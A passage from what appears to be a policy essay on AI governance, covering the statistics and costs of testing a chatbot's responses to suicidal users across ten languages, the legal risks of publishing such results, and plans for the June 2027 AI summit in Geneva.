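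The limit is set at 12 because a chatbot that fails 2% of the time would fail about 20 conversations in 1,000, and would have 12 or fewer failures by luck only about 4% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 2%. But even a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would exceed the limit in about one language out of five, so it would probably need a retest in at least one of the ten. To pass in every language the first time, a company would have to get the rate down to about 0.5%.

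Four pieces of evidence would settle whether the company had kept its pledge: the evaluator's contract, the version of the chatbot it tested, the number of failures in each language, and either the retest result or a screenshot of the warning. People could still argue about individual replies, so the evaluator should keep the transcripts for a second reviewer. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it switched to a new model.

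Having two clinicians each spend 15 minutes on each of 10,000 conversations would take 5,000 hours and cost $500,000 at $100 an hour. If they disagree about a quarter of the conversations, a third reader adds about $62,500. Writing the scenarios and running the project might add $300,000, bringing the total to a little over $860,000. The hourly rate and the $300,000 are guesses, but even twice the total would be less than a day and a half of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue. A small company couldn't afford it and would need to rely on results from the developer whose model it rents.

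Legal risk may deter companies from this kind of pledge more than the evaluator's fee does. A published table showing that a chatbot failed suicidal users in Tamil would help the next family that sued. This is a good reason for several companies to sign together.

### Geneva, 21 and 22 June 2027

Switzerland's stated aims for the next summit are mostly about who should take part. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, said that AI governance must put people at the centre. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that he wanted companies, researchers and civil society involved as well as governments. On 12 August, the Swiss cabinet, the Federal Council, set out the summit's broad outlines, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for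 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

Presenting these aims at the UN meeting connects the summit to a process open to every UN member, whereas a summit host chooses its guests. The UN plans to hold its next Global Dialogue in New York in 2027. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in January, may offer a rival forum. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester. If they do, Toronto's researchers will be able to score how well governments keep it.

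Geneva so far has one of the six features, a firm date. Rösti's aims don't assign a particular act to anyone, and a broad guest list could make that harder. But the date is already the deadline for the New Delhi pledge on usage data, so on 21 June Swiss officials could check in an afternoon which of the thirteen signatories have published some on their websites, and put the results on the opening slide.
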